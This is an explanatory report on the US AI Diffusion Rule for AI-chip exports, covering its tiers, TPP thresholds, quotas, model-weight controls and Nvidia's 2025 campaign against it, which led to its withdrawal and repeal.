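# Nvidia's campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule's withdrawal in 2025

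## US controls on AI chips before 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially titled the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a United States export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips most of them could import. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, publicly attacked the rule, and other technology companies and several governments also objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it. The rule extended export controls that had started with China in October 2022 and spread to roughly 45 countries a year later.

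### AI chips and Nvidia's position

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training a model means adjusting its weights repeatedly until its output improves, and almost all of the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw video-game images.

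The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick in arguments about chip policy, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand would need about four months. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. This explains why *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) gave a figure of thousands or even tens of thousands of chips for leading models.

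*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability about every eight months. Even so, the most advanced models have continued to need more computing power. According to the report, governments that want to slow a rival target chips because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas know-how leaks.

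Nvidia held over 80 per cent of the GPU market in January 2025, according to Goldman. That figure does not cover all AI chips, because Google and some other large buyers also design their own accelerators, but it is high enough that US controls on AI chips were for most purposes controls on Nvidia's exports.

### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over exports of sensitive goods and technology and directed the Commerce Department to carry out most of the controls. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this chain of authority.

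The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each type of controlled item. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the code and the destination, and sometimes on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. A licence requirement can still apply after the item leaves the United States. For example, a company in Dubai may need its own licence to transfer a controlled chip to a buyer in Cairo or to another company in Dubai.

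The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications under a policy that it announces in advance. Under a "presumption of approval", exporters can expect a licence unless something about the deal looks wrong. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, and case-by-case review falls between the two. Licence exceptions let exporters ship without applying if they meet set conditions. For example, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) created an exception for weaker data-centre chips and some powerful gaming chips. Exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if the government did not object.

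The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, and many of them never enter the United States. US export controls still cover them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on specified American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) introduced a version of the rule for advanced computing chips, and BIS widened it the next year. BIS also told chip factories to treat an order as a warning sign if it came from a listed country, or from a company headquartered in China, and was for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

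### Total processing performance

To control chips by strength, BIS needed a number that manufacturers could not argue with. The first version, in 2022, left room for dispute about how to count operations, and the 2023 rule replaced it with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score whichever speed the chipmaker publishes. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

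An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,824. At 16 bits it performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second, and 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high that relies on skipping zeros in the data, which doesn't count under the regulation.) Morrison Foerster reported that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 each. The main threshold for control is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, counting multiplications and additions separately.

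TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster works.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS introduced the first AI-chip controls, which applied to China, on 7 October 2022. It justified them mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and run autonomous systems. It also cited mass surveillance. BIS argued that exporters often could not tell whether a product would serve civilian or military research, because the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between them. It reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

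The 2022 definition of a controlled chip combined computing power with interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia stayed outside the definition by selling chips in China that had slower links but kept most of their arithmetic speed. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth test, as the National Law Review (2023) explained, and added one for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop Chinese buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under the limit.

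After October 2023, the strictest category covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. (An H100 has a density of about 19.) A second category covered weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers did not design or market for data centres, including most gaming hardware.

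The larger change in the 2023 rule was to extend the licence requirement beyond China and Macau. It now applied to every country in three lists within the EAR, except some close partners. The lists are Country Group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes, China included), and together they covered roughly 45 countries. A list on the legal site Mondaq includes Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Every buyer of a top data-centre chip in these countries needed a licence, including American cloud companies. BIS set a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for most buyers in the rest.

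The 2023 rule also required a licence to export the chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knew that they were going to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. Without this parent-company test, a supplier would have needed no licence to ship chips to a Chinese technology company's data centre in Germany or Singapore, because neither country was on the lists. BIS said that it wanted to prevent such companies from setting up servers abroad and training their models on them. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, so lawyers sometimes date the test to November. Whether the test still applied after May 2025 was later disputed.

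### What the 2023 controls left open

The parent-company test depended on what the exporter knew, so a buyer could hide a Chinese owner behind a shell company. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described US officials as worried about Chinese institutions using shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import chips. The wider problem is known as diversion, in which legally exported chips are passed to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an underground network that carried Nvidia chips into China, partly from sellers in Singapore, as Goldman recalled. Ordinary buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence under the 2023 rule. BIS added both countries to the licence requirement only in November 2026, citing diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's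 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A Chinese company could also rent the chips instead of buying them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). On that reading, a firm in Shanghai could lawfully train a model on a foreign company's H100s in a third country, though no one could lawfully sell it the same chips without a licence.

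US officials also worried that if the biggest computing clusters were built in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the United States would lose physical control of the machines that train the most capable models, even if every chip had arrived legally. Gulf states had the money and energy for very large data centres and wanted to build them, while American developers struggled to get permits and power. The 2023 rule let Washington block such projects but set no policy on how large they could become, so BIS had to negotiate each one. In the best-known case, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner before it got access to Nvidia chips. The talks lasted months and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, frustrated most of the parties. Officials did not think they could repeat the process country by country.

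Egan reported that in May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the Trump administration announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That annual total would fill fifty clusters the size of the ten-thousand-chip one in the example above.

### A rule in the last week of a presidency

The Biden administration responded to both concerns with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued as an interim final rule. A US agency usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final version. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS often uses this form for security controls because advance notice gives buyers time to stock up. In its 2023 rule, BIS said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese firms acquire key chipmaking equipment.

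BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took effect the same day. According to the bureau's page *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters had 120 days from publication before they had to comply with most provisions, which put the compliance date at 15 May 2025. The administration that wrote the rule left office almost four months before that date, when Donald Trump became president on 20 January.

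This made the rule easy to undo. No exporter had yet reorganised its business to comply, and the open comment period gave the new officials a chance to change the text. They could also replace it just as quickly with another interim final rule, or tell their enforcement staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster pointed out at the time that the new administration could implement the rule as written or alter it before May. The Congressional Review Act also gives Congress 60 days to strike down a new regulation by a special procedure. A statute would have been far harder to remove, because only another act of Congress could have repealed it.

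### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

Stopping the rule took four months. Getting it off the books took another eighteen.

- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule, with immediate effect.
- 15 January 2025: The Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes it as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The official record lists 67 public comments by mid-May.
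- 20 January 2025: Trump succeeds Biden.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to repeal and replace it.
- 15 May 2025: The compliance date passes without enforcement.
- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moves certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
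- Late February 2026: The White House's regulatory office receives a draft replacement from BIS, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", as the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports.
- 12 May 2026: GAO finds that the AI Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance that the parent-company test of 2023 still applies and always has. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) attributes the need for it to confusion across the industry.
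- 15–16 November 2026: BIS announces a new interim final rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and files it for public inspection. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when the dispute began, is by now its former chief executive, as Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, notes.
- 19 November 2026: The new rule takes effect. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, restores the licence requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and for the first time requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

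## How the rule rationed chips

Until January 2025, buyers in most countries could import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2025) required a licence to send a top-category AI chip "to or within any destination worldwide", but most orders could still go ahead under its exceptions and quotas. The rule treated orders differently depending on their size, where the buyer would install the chips, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

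### Which chips needed a licence

The worldwide licence requirement covered the more tightly controlled of the two chip categories from 2023, which includes the H100. Exporters of chips in the other category still needed a licence only for the countries that the 2023 rule had covered. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide, so an H100 that TSMC made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Brazil now needed a US licence or an exception.

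The rule had little effect on gamers. An exception called Advanced Computing Authorized let exporters send even very powerful chips anywhere except Macau and countries under arms embargoes, as long as the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, made this point in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the new rule. He added that the worldwide requirement did not cover Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip that the company had slowed down to sell in China.

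### Three groups of countries

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the partners as places that protect technology well and have technology industries that fit US security interests.

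The rule put Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal in Tier 2 even though all of them belong to NATO. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, inferred that officials had applied an unofficial second test. It inferred that they wanted partners whose own re-export controls and enforcement resembled the American ones, and that they saw some otherwise friendly countries as diversion risks.

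Tier 3 was Macau plus the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Tier 2 was every other country outside Tier 1, so India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Yemen. Brookings' *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership* put Tier 3 at about two dozen destinations and Tier 2 at about 150.

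The rule effectively blocked chip orders from Tier 3. BIS kept the presumption of denial and the parent-company test from 2023, and none of the new exceptions applied.

An order from a Tier 1 company for a Tier 1 site could go ahead under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exporter needed one signed statement from each buyer, promising not to pass the chips to any company outside Tier 1 or rent them to such a company for training the most advanced closed models. Once a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the statement to BIS. The buyer's parent company had to be from Tier 1 too, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception, even for a data centre in Frankfurt.

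### Small orders and chips still in production

Exporters had further options for Tier 2 orders. One exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered chips that were not yet finished products. An exporter could send them to a private company for development, production or storage, provided that neither the company nor the final customers were in Tier 3. Without this exception, a batch of processors might have needed a new licence each time it moved between a factory, a packaging plant and a warehouse. These shipments did not count against any country's quota. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a companion regulation published on 16 January narrowed both this exception and the one for Tier 1. For some types of chip, exporters could use either exception only if the chip's designer was on an approved list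 or met set criteria.

For finished chips, the simplest route was the small-order exception, officially called Low Processing Performance. It allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. At the price CSIS used, roughly $25,000 a chip, those would cost more than $40 million. Chips bought under the exception did not count against the country cap.

Several conditions made it hard for a buyer to exceed the allowance. BIS counted everything a buyer received from all its suppliers together, and it defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it had not yet reached the limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. The exporter also had to notify BIS before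 any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

The White House expected this exception to cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. But most orders does not necessarily mean most chips, because one large data centre can use more chips than dozens of universities. The exception did loosen controls for some buyers. CSIS pointed out that companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any controlled chip since 2023, and could now import a modest number without one.

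### The country cap

Larger orders needed an individual licence and were subject to the country cap. BIS would review applications for a Tier 2 country under a presumption of approval until the chips licensed for that country from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790 million TPP. After that, it would refuse further applications. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

The cap was first come, first served, and both foreign and local companies could use it up. Heim gave the example of Amazon's cloud business, which would leave less of the cap for everyone else if it got to a country first with an ordinary licence. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on it. The licences lasted one year instead of the usual four. These terms made it difficult for a company to reserve part of a cap for chips it had not yet ordered. BIS planned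 to publish each country's running total online.

A government could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP, by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House said such agreements would align the country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. BIS said in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it set no caps for the years after 2027 because security needs, the AI industry and geopolitics were changing too quickly.

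The cap of 790 million TPP for each Tier 2 country equals about 49,900 H100s. CSIS priced that many chips at around $1.25 billion and described them as more than double the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, noted on ChinaTalk that the fastest machine for modelling nuclear weapons in the United States had 44,000 GPUs, so any Tier 2 country could build one as large. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) instead compared the cap with the holdings of the big technology companies, and by that measure most countries could have only a fraction of the computing power of a single top American firm.

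BIS intended the cap to fall between those two marks. In a passage quoted by The Diplomat, it wrote that the policy would let buyers in these countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier". The arithmetic only partly supports this. The rule set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations. A cluster of 49,900 H100s could perform that many in about three and a half weeks at peak speed, or in about two months at 40 per cent of peak. A country that put its whole cap into one cluster could therefore have trained a model past that threshold. The cap would keep it short of the frontier only if the leading companies moved well beyond 10²⁶ by 2027 and the country divided its chips among many users.

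### Validated end users

Anyone planning something bigger had to become a validated end user. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in the autumn of 2024, and the rule split it in two. In both versions BIS approved a company once, and suppliers could then ship to its approved sites without a licence for each order. The company that owned the chips had to apply, and if a different company ran them, it needed its own approval.

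**Universal validated end users** were companies with their headquarters in Tier 1, such as Microsoft or Amazon. One approval covered data centres everywhere outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. The limits applied to where the company placed them:

- no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country;
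- for American companies, at least 50 per cent in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have installed 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. The 70,000 limit was still well above the ordinary country cap, and none of these chips would have counted against that cap. Because the limits were percentages, a company that doubled its computing power at home could also have doubled the number of chips it installed in a Tier 2 country such as Malaysia.

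These shares matched the existing market fairly closely. CSIS cited data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters in Tier 1 as a whole. Heim assumed that officials had looked at such figures and chosen percentages that would preserve that distribution.

**National validated end users** could be headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. A company like G42 would use this route. Each approval came with a quota that rose every quarter through 2025 and 2026. It started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The quota applied to the chips a company had installed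 at a given time, so chips that failed or that it sold no longer counted.

A company's quota was separate from the country cap. BIS illustrated this with an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC bought under ordinary licences counted against the host country's cap. Once ABC became a national validated end user, its new chips counted only against its own quota. A country with three approved companies could in principle have hosted almost a million H100s, nearly twenty times the cap.

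The text was less clear about the host government's role. In one place, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company. In another, it made companies eligible only if their government already had an arrangement with the United States. If either side cancelled the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the company's status.

### What operators had to accept

CSIS counted 19 certification and policy requirements for validated end users, many of them about the building and the people in it. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. The server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also had to screen everyone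 with unescorted access and keep out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country.

Other duties were meant to keep the operator away from Chinese suppliers and partners. It had to report joint ventures with companies based in Tier 3 and most investments they made in it. It also had to show that it no longer depended on those companies for advanced AI chips or certain networking equipment. CSIS expected this to be costly in many Tier 2 countries, where operators had often bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap. In effect, BIS had made the terms of the G42 deal standard for such operators.

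Each operator had to tell BIS twice a year how many controlled chips it had and where they were. Goodrich said a single inspection was not enough, citing reports that the operators of one data centre had shipped out all the equipment after passing a visit from Nvidia. National applicants also had to explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay would suggest that someone had moved the chips.

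Finally, the rule limited how validated end users could use their chips. Without permission from BIS, they could not train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside Tier 1, or rent out computing power for a company based outside Tier 1 to train one. They could fine-tune such a model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations, and they could run finished models for customers. These limits matter for judging the national quotas, because 320,000 H100s at peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four days. An operator with that many chips would have been kept from training a frontier model by its promise, not by a lack of hardware.

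### A data centre in a Tier 2 country

Suppose a company based in a Tier 2 country plans a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, about 1.58 billion TPP. The company has no special status, and its government has no agreement with Washington.

The small-order exception gives the buyer 1,700 H100s a year, or about 5,100 by the end of 2027, which is 5 per cent of the plan. The buyer can also apply for licences under the country cap, but even if nobody else in the country has imported a controlled chip since 2025, the cap would cover only half the data centre. An agreement between the two governments would double the cap to 99,800 H100s, which is almost exactly enough but would leave none for the country's other large buyers.

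By 2025 the company would probably buy chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, instead of H100s. CSIS's conversion implies a TPP of about 36,000 for a Blackwell B200, against roughly 15,800 for an H100, so the cap of 790 million TPP allows only about 22,000 B200s. The GB300, a later Blackwell product, has an implied TPP of about 60,000, which lowers the limit to 13,200. For 2027, CSIS used the research group Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, and calculated a limit of fewer than 6,400 chips.

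| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s | Estimated 2027 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 740 | 450 | 220 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 22,000 | 13,200 | 6,400 |
| Country cap with a US agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 44,000 | 26,400 | 12,700 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 | 40,800 |

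The conversions are rounded and come from CSIS. The figures for the doubled cap are twice those in the row above. The last column is a projection, and CSIS warned that Nvidia's chips might improve faster or slower than the trend.

The computing power allowed under the cap stays the same across the table. By the official measure, 6,400 chips in 2027 would do as much work as 49,900 H100s. But a capped country falls behind others, because a company in Tier 1 can replace 50,000 old chips with 50,000 new ones and end up with several times the computing power, while the capped country has to make do with fewer chips at each replacement. The scoring method can make this worse. Only a chip's highest score counts, so one that is exceptionally fast with very short numbers takes up a lot of the cap even if its owner trains models with longer ones.

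As a national validated end user, the company could install the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, enough for the whole project, and more than three times as many by 2027. The country cap would remain available for other buyers. In return, the company would have to meet all the security requirements, remove its Chinese equipment, and give BIS regular lists of its customers.

The government could also invite an American cloud company to build the data centre. If that company were a universal validated end user, it could place up to 7 per cent of its chips in the country, so it would need about 1.43 million H100s worldwide to place 100,000 there. The Tier 2 country could then have as much computing power as it had planned, but an American company would own it. Goodrich thought the largest cloud companies would find the approval process fairly easy, because they already met FedRAMP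 standards and had plenty of lawyers. He was less sure about small national cloud companies.

### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, because a rival that stole a trained model's weights could skip the training. It created a new code on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model was affected.

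The procedure for model weights resembled the one for chips. Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, but a company based in Tier 1 could use the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception to receive them anywhere outside Tier 3 if it stored them in a facility that met the main security standards. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. An American company could run its best model in its own data centre in Singapore but could not hand a copy to a Singaporean company. Customers in Singapore could still use the model over the internet, because they would receive its answers, not its weights.

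BIS also applied a new form of the foreign direct product rule to model weights. If a company outside the United States used controlled chips to train a model above the threshold, US export law covered the weights. A cloud company that helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train such a model was to treat the job as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So were closed models no more capable than the best open one, even if they had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. BIS saw little point in restricting a model when foreign buyers could download an equally good one. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. If a developer trained an open model further and kept the result private, the control applied only when the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations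 or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

To prevent theft, the storage rules required developers to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used and to limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection in six months or less, the developer had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. The compliance date for these standards, and for the main physical and personnel standards for data centres, was 15 January 2026, later than for the rest of the rule.

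### What officials said the rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the rule's preamble with the dangers of advanced models, citing assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could help people without expert training develop chemical or biological weapons. It also mentioned cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. But BIS argued that the same models could improve healthcare and education around the world if trustworthy organisations ran them securely. It therefore built a system of quotas and approvals instead of simply extending the China ban to more countries.

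Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put more weight on location. In BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), he said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, while helping American AI spread globally. The percentages for universal validated end users follow directly from the first aim. The second aim was partly commercial. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the ban on Chinese chips and networking equipment in approved data centres would have helped achieve this.

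Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that officials also wanted to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. Officials made a similar point less bluntly to the Carnegie Endowment, saying that the United States could ask for security commitments in exchange for access as long as Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand at home. The officials' judgement of China's capacity became one of the main points of dispute with Nvidia.

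Commerce wrote the rule, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy were to help review the caps each year. The White House said the rule followed ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign governments. Carnegie described the process within the government as long and "at times contentious", and blamed it for many of the compromises and special cases in the text. Sullivan presented the rule to reporters the day before its release. When they asked whether the administration had consulted Donald Trump's incoming team, he pointed to a "critical time window" in the competition with China, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.

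## What Nvidia did to oppose the rule

Nvidia first tried to stop the rule in private, while officials were still drafting it. When that failed, the company attacked the rule in public, and after 20 January 2025 it took its case to the Trump administration. Nvidia's statements, securities filings and lobbying disclosures document much of this campaign. Only news reports describe the private conversations, and most of them rely on anonymous sources. Jensen Huang ran the company throughout the campaign. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned as chief executive that day, a week before the government formally repealed most of the rule.

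### Private lobbying and the first public statements

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its release, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return* (Dangor, 2025). Dangor did not say which officials the companies approached or what changes they asked for. The White House said it had discussed the rule with companies and others for ten months, so Nvidia probably knew the outline of the plan long before the public did. It is unclear whether its lobbying softened any part of the text.

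Nvidia had a lot to lose from the rule. Citing Reuters, Dangor noted that the company earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, and that 17 per cent of its revenue came from China. Other foreign countries must therefore have brought in at least a third. That share includes sales to Tier 1 partners, whose companies could go on buying almost freely, but also sales to the Gulf states, where Goldman pointed out that Nvidia was trying to form partnerships with governments.

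Bloomberg published the main points of the draft on the evening of 8 January, five days before the rule's release. *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) described the three tiers and a limit of about 50,000 GPUs for most countries. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 1 per cent in late trading. In a statement to Bloomberg, the company called the plan a "last-minute rule" that would threaten economic growth and American leadership without reducing misuse. It added that worldwide demand for its chips was a chance to create jobs in the United States. The objection was firm but fairly ordinary for a company, and the quoted passages did not mention Biden or Trump.

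On 9 January 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, emailed reporters to urge Biden "to not preempt incoming President Trump", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia criticises Biden's plan to impose restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025), which carried the Reuters story. Finkle repeated the company's economic argument and said that the policy would help America's adversaries. He also made a new argument, that the decision should be left to Trump, who would take office eleven days later.

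Finkle's message made more sense as an appeal to Trump's advisers than to Biden. Nvidia was telling them, before they had taken a public position, that it saw the rule as an attempt to limit their options. Finkle is very unlikely to have expected the message to work on Biden, because officials had spent most of a year on the rule and a reminder that their time was nearly up was more likely to hurry them than to stop them.

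### Finkle's statement of 13 January

BIS released the rule on 13 January. The same day, Nvidia posted on its blog a seven-paragraph response by Finkle titled *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule*.

Finkle said very little about the rule's contents in his statement. He mentioned that it was more than 200 pages long and would not be enforceable for 120 days, but he did not mention the three tiers, the country caps, the validated end users or the control on model weights. He gave no estimate of lost sales and named Nvidia only in the title and the line identifying him. He presented the rule as harming the United States and everyone abroad who used American technology.

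Finkle spent most of the statement praising the first Trump administration and criticizing the Biden administration. He said the first Trump administration had "laid the foundation for America's current strength and success in AI" by letting companies compete without endangering national security. He accused the Biden administration of producing a "regulatory morass" in secret, of "sweeping overreach" and of trying to "rig market outcomes". This was the language of a Republican campaign against regulation. The complaint about secrecy is a little odd because Nvidia had lobbied against the draft, though Finkle may have meant that BIS issued the rule without first publishing a proposal for comment.

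Finkle generously gave Trump, who was about to succeed Biden, credit for the success of American AI. Goldman dated the steep rise in Nvidia's share price to the spring of 2023, when Biden had been president for more than two years. Someone trying to persuade Biden's officials could have said instead that American AI had flourished while they were in office and that they were now putting it at risk.

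The last paragraph makes the intended audience clearer. It begins with the 120-day delay, which meant that only the next administration could enforce the rule. It then cites the first Trump administration again, as proof that America wins by innovating and sharing its technology. It ends with Finkle writing that Nvidia looks forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". Dangor read this as a wish to go back to Trump's policies, which seems right, since Finkle had just named Trump's first administration. Taken literally, though, Finkle was hoping for the return of policies rather than a person, and he did not ask anyone to do anything.

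Going back would have meant more than dropping the new rule. In its annual report for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia listed the export controls that had affected its chips over the previous three years:

- In August 2022, the government required licences to send the A100 and H100 to China and Russia.
- In July 2023, it told Nvidia that some A100 and H100 products also needed licences for certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East.
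- In October 2023, it announced the wider controls on some 45 countries.
- In January 2025, it published the AI Diffusion Rule.

Every item dates from Biden's presidency. If Trump had restored his first-term chip policies, Nvidia could have sold its best chips in China again. Finkle did not openly ask for that, and there was little reason to think Trump would agree to it.

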